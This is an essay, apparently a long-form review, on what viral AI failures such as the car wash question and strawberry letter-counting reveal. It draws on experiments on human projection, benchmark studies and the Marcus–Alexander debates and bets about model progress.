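The failures that people like to share are usually on questions that a child could answer. When a person makes such a mistake, it is good evidence of low ability. Suppose a strong maths student gets 1 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard questions wrong, while a weak student gets 20 percent and 90 percent wrong. The weak student is 20 times as likely as the strong one to miss an easy question but only 1.5 times as likely to miss a hard one, so an easy mistake is much stronger evidence that a student is weak.

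Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested whether people reason about AI in the same way, which they call human projection. In their model, a person expects a task's difficulty for an AI to be λ times its difficulty for humans plus (1 − λ) times its actual difficulty for the AI. When λ is 0, the person judges the difficulty correctly, and when λ is 1, they assume the task is as hard for the AI as it is for humans.

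In their first experiment, the researchers used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty by the share of adults who got each problem wrong, then gave each problem once to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82 percent right, compared with 67 percent for people. Human difficulty did not help predict its mistakes, because it missed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard.

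Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder. One group of 911 people estimated the chance that ChatGPT had solved particular problems, and another group of 222 estimated the chance that a randomly chosen person had. When the share of people who got a problem wrong rose by ten percentage points, estimates for a person fell by nearly 7 points and estimates for ChatGPT fell by about 3. Participants gave ChatGPT around a 90 percent chance on the easiest problems and 65 percent on the hardest, which was too high for the easy problems and too low for the hard ones.

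The researchers then showed about 800 of the participants in the ChatGPT group how it had done on one other problem, and asked them to revise an estimate. A failure lowered the estimate more if people found the failed problem easy, and a success raised it more if people found the problem hard. The size of the change differed between the experiment's easy and hard problems by roughly 5 points for failures and 13 points for successes. So participants read too much into failures on easy problems and even more into successes on hard ones, which may be one reason cherry-picked successes also impress people.

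These participants were mistaken because of how that version of ChatGPT happened to perform on those problems. Dreyfuss and Raux don't claim that how hard people find a problem never predicts an AI's performance on it. If the same problems were hard for an AI as for people, its failure on an easy one would be as informative as people think.

Another experiment examined what people do after seeing many results. Participants worked through 60 problems, half of them easy for people and half hard, and chose each time whether to give the problem to a person or an AI. People got 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones right, while the AI got 66 percent of both, so the best policy was to use people for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones. Among 59 participants who used an AI called Morgan, with a humanlike logo, 34 percent ended up choosing it for everything and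 55 percent ended up using the best policy. Among 58 who used the same AI under the name "black box", the figures were 15 percent and 73 percent. The evidence that a less humanlike presentation improves decisions is still fairly thin, because in an earlier and larger sample the "black box" name reduced use of the AI for everything but didn't increase use of the best policy. The researchers suspected that participants in that sample had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they ran the smaller experiment with clearer labels.

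The researchers also tested their hypothesis outside mathematics, on a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dewey, on the website ParentData, matches each question to one in a collection whose answers people have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install it, or a recommendation for baby food. Neither answer helps, but the installation advice is a more understandable mistake.

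Dreyfuss and Raux found five pairs of real failures like this, which other parents had rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They recruited 905 parents and expectant parents and showed each three useful answers followed by two failures, which were reasonable for 451 participants and unreasonable for the other 454. Participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80 percent further after the unreasonable failures, and their trust fell 75 percent further. At the end, 39 percent of those who had seen unreasonable failures asked for a link to the chatbot instead of a list of articles, compared with 49 percent of those who had seen reasonable ones.

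In the following three weeks, 1.3 percent of the group that saw unreasonable failures used Dewey (about 6 people), compared with 3.3 percent of the other group (about 15). With so few users, the difference in use is much less certain than the difference in what people believed. Since most of Dewey's answers were very useful, some participants probably gave up a good tool because its mistakes looked strange.

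A preregistered experiment, one whose hypotheses were published in advance, only partly supports this. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's attempts to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. Each person saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents each time it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But it was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

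This result makes a large effect unlikely in that setting, but errors on easy diagrams could still have lowered bids by 3 or 4 cents more than errors on hard ones, which is as much as two additional errors did. A questionnaire also produced some evidence for the original hypothesis. People's expectations of how useful AI would be to them changed less favourably after errors on easy diagrams than after errors on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that difficulty may affect what people believe about a tool without affecting how much they will pay for it. They also point out that the pattern of errors was easy to notice in both conditions, so participants could learn what the tool was bad at.

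Another likely reason for the difference is that these participants saw ten attempts and a summary of the error rate, so they had less need to guess the tool's overall ability from the type of mistake it made. People looking at a screenshot are more like the participants who saw ChatGPT attempt a single maths problem, because they see a failure without the error rate. Anthis and colleagues did find that people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid significantly less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. They hadn't predicted this, so it needs testing again. If it holds up, silly mistakes may be most persuasive to people who know least about AI.

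## Why do capable models fail easy questions?

On 15 February 2026 a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car, and added, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. The post drew 943 comments on the technology forum Hacker News. According to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, sceptics took the answers as confirmation that AI isn't so intelligent, while AI's defenders blamed the question for leaving out information. Researchers soon began experimenting with the question, so we know much more about this failure than about most viral ones.

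### Opper's test

Four days after the post, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reported a larger test by Opper, a company that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and explain its reasoning. On the first run, 11 of the 53 got it right. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five were right every time, 15 some of the time and 33 never.

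The overall success rate hardly changed with repetition, from 21 percent on the first run to 20 percent across the 530 later answers, although Wunderlich says the results got worse. The repeats showed which of the first results were flukes. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and then wrong ten times in a row, while GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was wrong at first and then right six times out of ten.

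Sonar's one correct answer also came with a bizarre argument that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the later runs, Sonar produced the same argument but recommended walking.

Scores on this question didn't follow general ability. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old, small model, was right all ten times. The newer and much more capable GPT-5.2 was wrong all ten times, and Google's own Gemini 2.5 Pro was right only four times.

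Opper also had a human baseline from Rapidata, a polling company that gave 10,000 people the same question and the same two options. Of these people, 71.5 percent chose to drive, and only seven of the models did better. Wunderlich describes the people polled as having "no time to think", so the figure is probably too low for people who are paying attention. It also isn't quite comparable to a model's score. GPT-5 varied between attempts, getting seven out of ten right, but the human figure could mean that about 70 percent of people would always get the question right and the rest would always get it wrong.

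Opper has a commercial interest, because the article recommends giving models more context to make them more reliable, and Opper sells tools for doing that. But it published the data from every run, and independent studies have found the same basic error.

### Settings and prompts

Opper used each company's default settings, so its results don't show the best each model could do. Some models work through a problem at length only if a developer turns that option on. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, said the models that failed the question were typically smaller or had "thinking" switched off.

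Some of Opper's results support him. The reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten, and the version without reasoning was never right. One person on Hacker News reported that Claude Opus 4.5, which scored zero in Opper's test, answered correctly with medium reasoning. But Sonar Reasoning Pro also scored zero, Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time. The same person on Hacker News found that GPT-5.2 recommended walking even with high reasoning, but recommended driving once they added that the car was at home.

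That last result seems to support the people who called the question unclear, since a model might assume that the car is already at the car wash. Jo (2026) tested this more carefully in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, running each prompt 20 times on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a distance of 100 metres. With the bare question, Claude was never right. When told that the user's Honda Civic was parked in the driveway, it still recommended walking 14 times out of 20, so the missing information can't be the main reason it failed.

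A different kind of instruction helped much more. Jo told Claude to set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, but gave it no facts about the car. Claude was right 17 times out of 20 (85 percent). All 17 correct answers described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while the three wrong ones described it as getting the person there. Each piece of an LLM's answer depends on the text so far, so writing down the task first probably helped Claude take the car's location into account. Accuracy was 95 percent when Jo added facts about the car to the instruction, and 100 percent when Jo also added background about a recent road trip.

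| What Jo gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 0 |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The role and facts about the user and car | 6 |
| The role and the four steps | 17 |
| The role, the four steps and the facts | 19 |
| All of these and more background | 20 |

Wunderlich wrote that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that scored zero. Jo's experiment shows that this is wrong for at least one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The instruction didn't mention cars or driving, so it can't have revealed the answer.

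Jo works on a product that coaches people during job interviews, and first noticed the effect when the product answered "drive" while other chatbots answered "walk". Later the product started to fail too. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the same four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, with extended thinking off. With the original short prompt, the model was right 20 times out of 20, then 100 out of 100 in a second run. But when the steps were part of the product's own prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines, the model was right 0 percent of the time with one job applicant's profile and 30 percent with another's.

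Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion first. In one case Claude began with "Short answer: Walk" and then went through the four steps, correctly noting that the car had to be there. The long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, so the order may not have been the only cause. Still, the comparison shows that a working prompt can stop working when people add unrelated instructions. The order may have mattered in Opper's test too. If a model had to fill in its choice before its reasoning, the reasoning came too late to improve the choice.

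### How models weigh the distance

These experiments show that the answer can change, but they don't show what leads a model to recommend walking in the first place. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied this in seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Like Hu and Levy, they read the models' next-word probabilities instead of asking for a written answer. They added "Final:" after the question and compared "walk" with "drive". Their score is

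s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means that walking is a more probable answer than driving, and a negative score means the opposite. At a score of 2.2, walking is about nine times as probable as driving. When the car wash was 100 metres away, walking was the more probable answer for six of the seven models in all six wordings of the question.

The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, and did the same with a trip to get coffee. It makes sense to walk to a nearby coffee shop and drive to a distant one, but the car has to go to the car wash at any distance. If a model treated this as a firm requirement, its score for the car wash would always be below zero. What they found instead was roughly

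s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee) + δ,

where δ is a negative number that stays about the same at every distance. The need to bring the car makes driving more probable, but it is only one consideration, and at short distances the preference for walking outweighs it. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Starts to favour driving to coffee | Starts to favour driving to car wash |
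|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | not within 100 km | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away. GPT-OSS-20B favoured walking 100 kilometres for coffee, which suggests that these instant preferences are a crude guide to the answer a model would give if it could write one out.

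Li and colleagues also changed either the phrase about the distance or the phrase about the purpose of the trip. Changing the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the purpose usually had a smaller effect, and not always in the same direction. The size of the difference depended heavily on the replacement words, so the researchers rely more on the results from varying the distance.

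This study also helps explain an odd result in Opper's test, where GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was right only once in ten tries. Li and colleagues found that it favoured driving in all six wordings of the car wash question, and in 16 of 18 prompts when they included similar questions about a petrol station and a tyre shop. The main difference is probably that Opper had the model write an answer, while Li and colleagues measured its preference before it wrote anything. When they had it write answers to two other sets of similar questions, it was right only 32 and 48 percent of the time. The model may start by writing about the short distance, which then makes "walk" more likely, but they didn't test this.

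GPT-OSS-120B's instant preference for driving wasn't a sign of better reasoning either. The model had only a slight preference for walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away, so the need to bring the car was enough to switch its preference to driving. Its score still fell with distance in much the same way as the other models' scores.

The test's tyre shop question is flawed. It counts driving as correct when the car has a flat tyre, but the researchers' own list of hidden requirements gives driving on a flat tyre as an example of something that won't work. The car wash question has a much clearer answer, and the pattern of results was the same.

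### Right answers for the wrong reason

A model that always says "drive" will get the car wash question right. To detect such a model, Li and colleagues changed the purpose of the trip. Someone who only wants to buy a gift card from a nearby car wash can walk, so a model that considers the purpose should change its answer.

The researchers built 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removes the hidden requirement. Human raters had to agree on the best answer to both versions. The researchers then asked ten models each question seven times. They scored each model by taking how often it applied the requirement when it was present and subtracting how often it did so when it was absent. A perfect model would score 100. A model that always answers "drive" would score zero, although it would get every question of the original type right.

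| | Right when the requirement applies (%) | Applies it when absent (%) | Difference | Right on questions like the car wash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 | 88 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 17 | 83 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94 | 23 | 71 | 69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 | 61 | 47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 | 41 | 28 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 | 87 | not given |

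All ten models applied requirements that didn't exist more often than they missed real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a requirement, but it sometimes chose driving when nothing required it. The human score is somewhat inflated because the researchers kept only the questions on which these same raters mostly agreed.

The last column covers questions in which an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. On average, the ten models answered 73 percent of these correctly, compared with 92 to nearly 100 percent for the four other types of requirement, such as the shop offering the service or somebody being able to carry the item. The models therefore have a specific weakness with this type of requirement, and don't ignore unstated requirements in general.

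These pairs also raise the question of whether a prompt that seems to fix the problem just makes one answer more likely. Jo never asked Claude about a trip that didn't need the car, so the four steps might have made it favour driving in general. The correct answers described the task differently, which suggests that the steps did more than that. But when Li and colleagues tried three similar instructions on four models, only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved the difference between the two versions, and only by 4 points. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, made DeepSeek R1 apply requirements that weren't there 31 percentage points more often.

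### Wider tests and newer models

Models fail several kinds of easy question besides the car wash. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. In one, a user whose internet connection is down asks whether to google the solution or call the provider. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored highest, at 80.3 percent. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 39.7 percent, while the newer GPT-5.4 scored 70.7 percent without extended thinking.

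Questions with a hidden physical requirement were among the hardest. Models averaged 40 percent on them, and GPT-4o got none right. Thinking at length added only about 3 points overall. It seemed to help in some categories and hurt in others, but each category has just five questions. Tang reports ten runs per question but also 300 answers per model, which would mean three runs. The category scores fit three runs better, so a 27-point change in a category would be only four answers out of 15.

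Tang had no formal human baseline, and some of the questions are less obvious than they look. One is whether to walk or sail to a repair dock when your boat needs repairs. The intended answer is to sail, but a sensible person might first ask whether the boat can still sail.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested some more recent models in July 2026. The paper calls the underlying problem salience bias, meaning that prominent details such as numbers lead a model to start calculating and overlook whether the plan can work. Its 1,145 questions ask for help with impossible plans, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A good answer has to point out the flaw and not carry on with the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did this 54.8 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 did it 45.5 percent of the time. Eight of the 12 models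 were below 30 percent.

These scores look terrible, but they come from an adversarially collected test. The researchers had a strong model attempt each candidate question and kept the ones it failed. If the model spotted the problem too easily, another model rewrote the question to hide it better. Wu and colleagues say they designed the test to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how common those weaknesses are. Comparisons between similar models are a little more informative. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 10 points higher than Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.5 scored about 4 points higher than GPT-5.4.

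Models in the test also failed in a different way, by mentioning the problem and then helping with the impossible plan anyway. GPT-5.5 did this on 22 percent of the questions and GLM-5.1 on 44 percent. When the researchers asked about the relevant facts without the misleading task, the models often knew them. They conclude that the bias is a failure to use knowledge, not a lack of it. This is convincing for the answers that mentioned the problem, because the model had clearly seen it, but less so for the many answers that never did.

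Results for 2026 models on the car wash question itself are mixed. Nate, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked ChatGPT 5.4 once and got an essay recommending walking, while Claude replied in a sentence that he needed the car there. In informal tests in March, the blogger chorrocks got more wrong answers than right ones, as described in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. The perfect scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the table above are better evidence, because they cover 16 different questions. However, Li and colleagues warn that models may have learned from the publicity about the original question. Their tests ended in July 2026, so the results don't cover models released since then.

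### Why letters are hard to count

Chatbots are also famous for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". This mistake has a different cause, which is the way an LLM receives text.

1. Before training, developers choose a vocabulary of pieces of text, called tokens. A token can be a whole word, part of a word or a single character.
2. When a user types something, a program splits it into these tokens. In an example from Grzankowski and colleagues, "strawberry" becomes "str", "aw" and "berry".
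3. The program replaces each token with its number in the vocabulary. The three pieces might become 412, 87 and 9301.
4. The model looks up a long list of values for each number, which it learned in training, and does all its calculations with those values.

The model therefore never receives the letters. The number 9301 doesn't show that "berry" contains two r's, just as the sound of a word doesn't directly show how to spell it. To count correctly, the model must have learned from other text that "str" contains one "r", "aw" none and "berry" two, and must then add them up. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem of perception, and think it is weak evidence about how well the model reasons.

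A user can test this explanation by typing the word with a space between the letters. The model will then usually receive each letter separately, so it should count them better. If it still can't count them, tokens aren't the whole explanation. The user can also ask a model with programming tools to write a short program, which can read the letters directly.

### Will these errors last?

A larger model that uses tokens still won't receive the individual letters, so the cause of the spelling mistakes could last for years. But models may stop making the mistakes sooner, because they can learn how more tokens are spelled, write a word out letter by letter before counting, or use a program. Developers could also build models that read individual characters.

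The car wash error depends on how strongly a model weighs the distance against the purpose of the trip. In July 2026 some models got every question of this type right while others got fewer than half, so the error is not inevitable for LLMs. Training could remove it fairly soon. But training a model on the famous question might only teach it to say "drive", and a developer who didn't also ask about the gift card would wrongly think they had solved the problem. Other misleading details could still cause similar mistakes.

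When a model points out a problem with a user's plan and then goes along with it anyway, more knowledge probably won't help much, because the model has already used what it needed to know. It has to tell the user more readily that the plan won't work. Errors caused by a setting or a badly arranged prompt are the easiest to fix, since users and developers can correct them without waiting for a new model.

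The error in Kévin's post was real and easy to reproduce. Unlike most screenshots, the post also pointed to a weakness that affects other questions, but four wrong answers couldn't show how far that weakness extended. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the car wash question wrong all ten times in Opper's test and all 20 times when Jo asked the bare question. Yet it correctly answered 69 percent of Li and colleagues' questions of the same type, and at least 95 percent of those with other hidden requirements. Anyone who judged the model by the car wash question alone would have greatly underestimated it.

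## Did past failures predict what later models could not do?

The car wash question didn't become famous until 2026, so we have to look at older failures to see what happens to a well-known one over several years. The best record of these comes from an argument between the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander about what it means when a new model correctly answers questions that an old one got wrong.

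### The lists and the first retest

In January 2020 Marcus published a list of easy problems that GPT-2 got wrong. Like its successor GPT-3, GPT-2 only continued text, so each problem was an unfinished sentence. When Marcus wrote that he had put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. He saw GPT-2 as a very expensive test of the idea that a system can learn to reason from data with almost nothing built in. He concluded that the idea had failed so far and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

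GPT-3 came out later that year and did better on many such problems. In August Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published a new list of failures in MIT Technology Review. In one example, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, can't smell anything wrong and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis sorted the failures into types, including errors in physical, social and biological reasoning and in keeping track of objects.

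Alexander had written that DALL-E 2, an OpenAI program that makes pictures from written descriptions, made silly mistakes that would probably disappear within months. When some readers disagreed, he defended the prediction in *My Bet* (June 2022) by giving a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts from the GPT-2 list and six from the GPT-3 list. It got between five and seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly he marked them, and he gave it 4.5 out of six on the later list. For example, it counted three trophies, and it had the thirsty person take a sip to see whether the grape juice had spoiled the drink.

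The model got the half mark on a question about a lawyer whose suit trousers are stained and who owns a stylish bathing suit. Its answer still had him wear the bathing suit to court, but added that this would not normally be appropriate.

Alexander thought the prompts caused some of the remaining failures. Marcus had written "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent", expecting "English", and the model continued with "Spanish". But an American writing in English rarely mentions being fluent in English, so "Spanish" is a sensible continuation. When Alexander asked instead for the likely first language of someone who grew up in Trenton, the model answered "English".

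Alexander concluded that Marcus might be right that models like GPT lack something essential to human intelligence, but that none of Marcus's examples showed it, because later models kept getting them right. He compared the examples to a flaw in ELIZA, a primitive early chatbot that would greet a user again in the middle of a long conversation. A programmer could easily fix that, but ELIZA would still have nothing like human intelligence.

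### Marcus's reply and Davis's objection

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), accepted that newer models were more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he argued that they had merely been trained on more text and still had no model of how the world works. He thought the examples illustrated general problems, and that OpenAI had fixed some of the examples without fixing any of the problems.

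Davis had just found another example on his first attempt. He asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and added "Let's think step by step", a phrase that often improved its answers. GPT-3 answered that a new cow would have to be born, which takes nine months, so the cow would be alive again in nine months.

Marcus also explained why his evidence was limited. OpenAI had never given him and Davis the access to GPT-3 they asked for in 2020, so they used someone else's to run about 150 examples, all of which they published. He said this could give them only "a pretty good hunch", and that any particular example might not hold up.

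Davis then objected that Alexander had retested only the prompts the old model got wrong. If the new model had started failing prompts the old one got right, Alexander couldn't have noticed.

Suppose a model gets each of 100 questions right half the time and never improves. On the first test it gets about 50 wrong. Somebody who retests only those 50 will see it get about 25 right, and may report that half of its failures have been fixed. Retesting all 100 would still give a score of about 50, because the model would also get about 25 of the questions it originally got right wrong.

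An unchanged model will pass a retest on questions it failed about as often as it passes similar questions in general. A retest is evidence of improvement only if the new score is clearly higher than that rate.

Chance successes on a retest are a serious problem for Alexander's six GPT-3 prompts and a smaller one for the nine GPT-2 prompts. If the original GPT-3 got prompts like these right half the time, an unchanged model would get at least four of the six right on a retest 34 percent of the time. If GPT-2 got such prompts right one time in five, an unchanged model would get five or more of the nine right only 2 percent of the time.

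The proper check was to put the full set of questions from the Technology Review article to the newer version of GPT-3. According to Marcus, Davis did this and found a much more modest improvement, with fewer absurd answers and some old failures fixed, but some answers worse than before. So Alexander's retest was good evidence that models had improved since GPT-2, which Marcus already accepted, but weak evidence of a large improvement since the first GPT-3.

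It was also weak evidence about the effect of model size. Alexander called the newer model a bigger version of GPT-3, but Marcus identified it as InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Any improvement might have come from that training rather than from size.

### What they actually disagreed about

Marcus offered to bet Alexander that he and Davis would find lots of failures in GPT-4's physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, if OpenAI gave them unrestricted access and the model was basically the same design with more data. Alexander declined because he also expected them to find plenty.

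Marcus thinks that GPT's ridiculous mistakes show that it lacks a specific ability to model the world, while Alexander thinks that this ability comes in degrees and grows out of simpler pattern matching. To illustrate this, Alexander put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73 percent right, compared with 63 percent for GPT-3. These figures fit scores of 11 and 9.5 out of 15, a gap of about a question and a half. He argued that the child has all the parts of the brain that adults have, so silly answers don't prove that a mind lacks the basic machinery for reasoning.

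One child and 15 questions can't show much about how GPT-3 compares with children, and earlier GPT models had already failed these questions. But the example counters a simple version of Marcus's argument, that anyone who could model the world would never make such mistakes. It doesn't show that the child and GPT-3 make mistakes for the same reason. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* (2022), Marcus added that copying human weaknesses is a poor standard for general intelligence. People are bad at arithmetic, but nobody could claim that a machine had general intelligence because it made arithmetic errors.

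Alexander also argued from the trend across models. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had about 100 billion and reasoned noticeably better, though still fairly badly. He put the human brain at 100 trillion, a thousand times more than GPT-3, but called that an irresponsible guess. He didn't see how the poor reasoning of these much smaller models could show that a brain-sized model would fail. He didn't claim to know that it would succeed either, and put the chance that reasoning comes from scale in this way at close to 50%.

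Marcus answered that he had never claimed proof. Alexander had written that Marcus thought GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end, but Marcus called them "evidence (not proof)" that researchers should look seriously at alternatives. Alexander acknowledged the complaint in *Open Thread 228*, and his essay now says "provide evidence". Marcus also cited BIG-bench, a new study in which some abilities improved as models got larger and others didn't. This is much better evidence than either of Marcus's lists because the researchers measured many tasks across models of different sizes.

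By then Marcus had given a 90 percent chance that human-level AI would need a paradigm shift, meaning a basic change of method and not just larger models, and Alexander had given 60 percent. Marcus gave an 80 percent chance that it would need symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, and Alexander gave 34 percent. Retesting old prompts could hardly settle their disagreement, since both men expected new models to pass many of them and critics to find new failures.

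### The retests with GPT-4 and o1

When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, a reader gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's post and told it to complete each in 50 words or fewer. The reader judged all 15 answers correct.

Davis's objection applies here too, because the prompts were all ones that earlier models had failed, and nobody checked whether the newer model failed any that they had passed. But a perfect score is much harder to explain by luck, since a model with the 63 percent success rate of Alexander's GPT-3 would get all 15 right only about one time in a thousand. The instruction may also have helped by making it clearer that the prompts were questions and not the start of a story.

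The reader then asked Marcus for prompts that would make GPT-4 look stupid and would mostly still work on GPT-5. These would be more useful than another list because they would test whether a critic can identify lasting weaknesses.

Marcus asked ChatGPT for a table of every American state with its population, area and median household income, and it left states out. He also asked it to add population density to the table, and to count the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. After finding mistakes, he compared the excitement about general intelligence to "the madness of crowds". He had used the free version, which ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. In February 2025, a critic with a $20-a-month subscription gave the same questions to o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, which listed all 50 states and made none of the mistakes Marcus had reported.

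The retest was informal. The critic counted vowels in the names of American states instead of Canadian provinces, and thought the table probably still contained some errors. But o1 was already on sale when Marcus ran his test, so his examples were out of date as evidence about the best models before he published them. o1 also had extra training in reasoning, so its success doesn't show that larger models alone would have fixed the problem.

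### The image bet

In the dispute over DALL-E 2, a commenter called Vitor thought the program's confusions went to "the very heart of the issue", because following a detailed description requires an internal model of the world. He thought truly solving this might be as hard as building human-level AI. In June 2022 he and Alexander bet $100, on terms fixed in advance, on whether AI could follow such descriptions within three years.

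They agreed on five scenes, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail, and a fox wearing lipstick in an astronaut's arms. DALL-E 2 tended to include the right things in the wrong arrangement, such as putting the lipstick on the astronaut instead of the fox. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would get ten attempts at each scene. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five scenes, at least one attempt was correct in every detail. Gwern would settle disagreements.

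Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025) that he declared victory in September 2022, three months into the bet, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge, a company that employs people to label data for AI developers, had his team judge the pictures. They accepted only the cat in a top hat. The llama's bell wasn't clearly a bell, and the farmer in a cathedral didn't look much like a farmer or seem to be in a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim.

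| Date | Image generator | Scenes correct out of 5 | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, then 1 | Alexander, then Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander, unconfirmed |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander; Gwern agreed that he had won |

The terms were generous to the AI. Suppose a generator got only one picture in ten right, whatever the scene. With ten attempts at a scene, it would have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one correct picture. That would give it a 77 percent chance of getting three or more scenes right and winning the bet. Alexander came to think the judges were right to reject the earlier programs, which seemed to get some scenes right by coincidence.

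GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try, which was much better than the terms required. A generator that was right one time in ten would do that once in 100,000 attempts. Five pictures are a small sample, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 48 to 100 percent. But Vitor's specific forecast was clearly wrong, and he conceded.

Alexander's forecasts were too optimistic about timing. He had expected a few months of research to fix the problems. He had also guessed that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger but otherwise basically the same, and that it would solve them all. DALL-E 3 came out in that time, but Surge's team judged that it got only two of the five scenes right. Bettors on an online prediction market had put Alexander's chance of winning by the end of 2023 at 62 percent, and those who had bet on him were angry with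 Chen.

In *Open Thread 390* (2025), Alexander admitted that he had also behaved badly towards Vitor. He had slightly changed the terms of the bet to suit the programs' limitations, for example by letting robots stand in for people, whom some early programs refused to draw. He had also claimed victory, retracted the claim and claimed victory again. He did all this without consulting Vitor.

In his victory post, Alexander said the bet was about whether AI would "master image compositionality", or combine the parts of a description correctly. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus granted that Alexander had won the bet but did not accept that AI had mastered compositionality. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, ordered from left to right, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times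 in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

Marcus is right about the word "master", and Alexander had partly anticipated him. Alexander's post included a harder request, for a fox in lipstick with a basketball, a newspaper and a raven holding a key, and GPT-4o couldn't get it quite right. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long description after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove it. The two men disagree about whether failing at longer descriptions shows that the program can't relate the parts of a sentence, or that it can do so only up to a certain level of complexity. The results fit the second view better, because a program that couldn't do this at all would not have drawn all five of the shorter scenes correctly. GPT-4o still falls far short of a careful human artist, who can keep checking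 the description.

### The exam bet

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar bet after ChatGPT got a D on his labour economics midterm. In *AI Bet!* (2023), he reasoned that at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of what is promised, and that enthusiasm about AI looked like mass hysteria. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, bet him $500 that an AI, given one try at each exam, would get an A on at least five of Caplan's six most recent midterms by 30 January 2029.

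About three months later, GPT-4 took the same midterm and scored 73 out of 100. An A started at 60, and the score would have been the fourth highest in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029, and that "base rates have clearly failed me." He didn't concede the bet, because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck.

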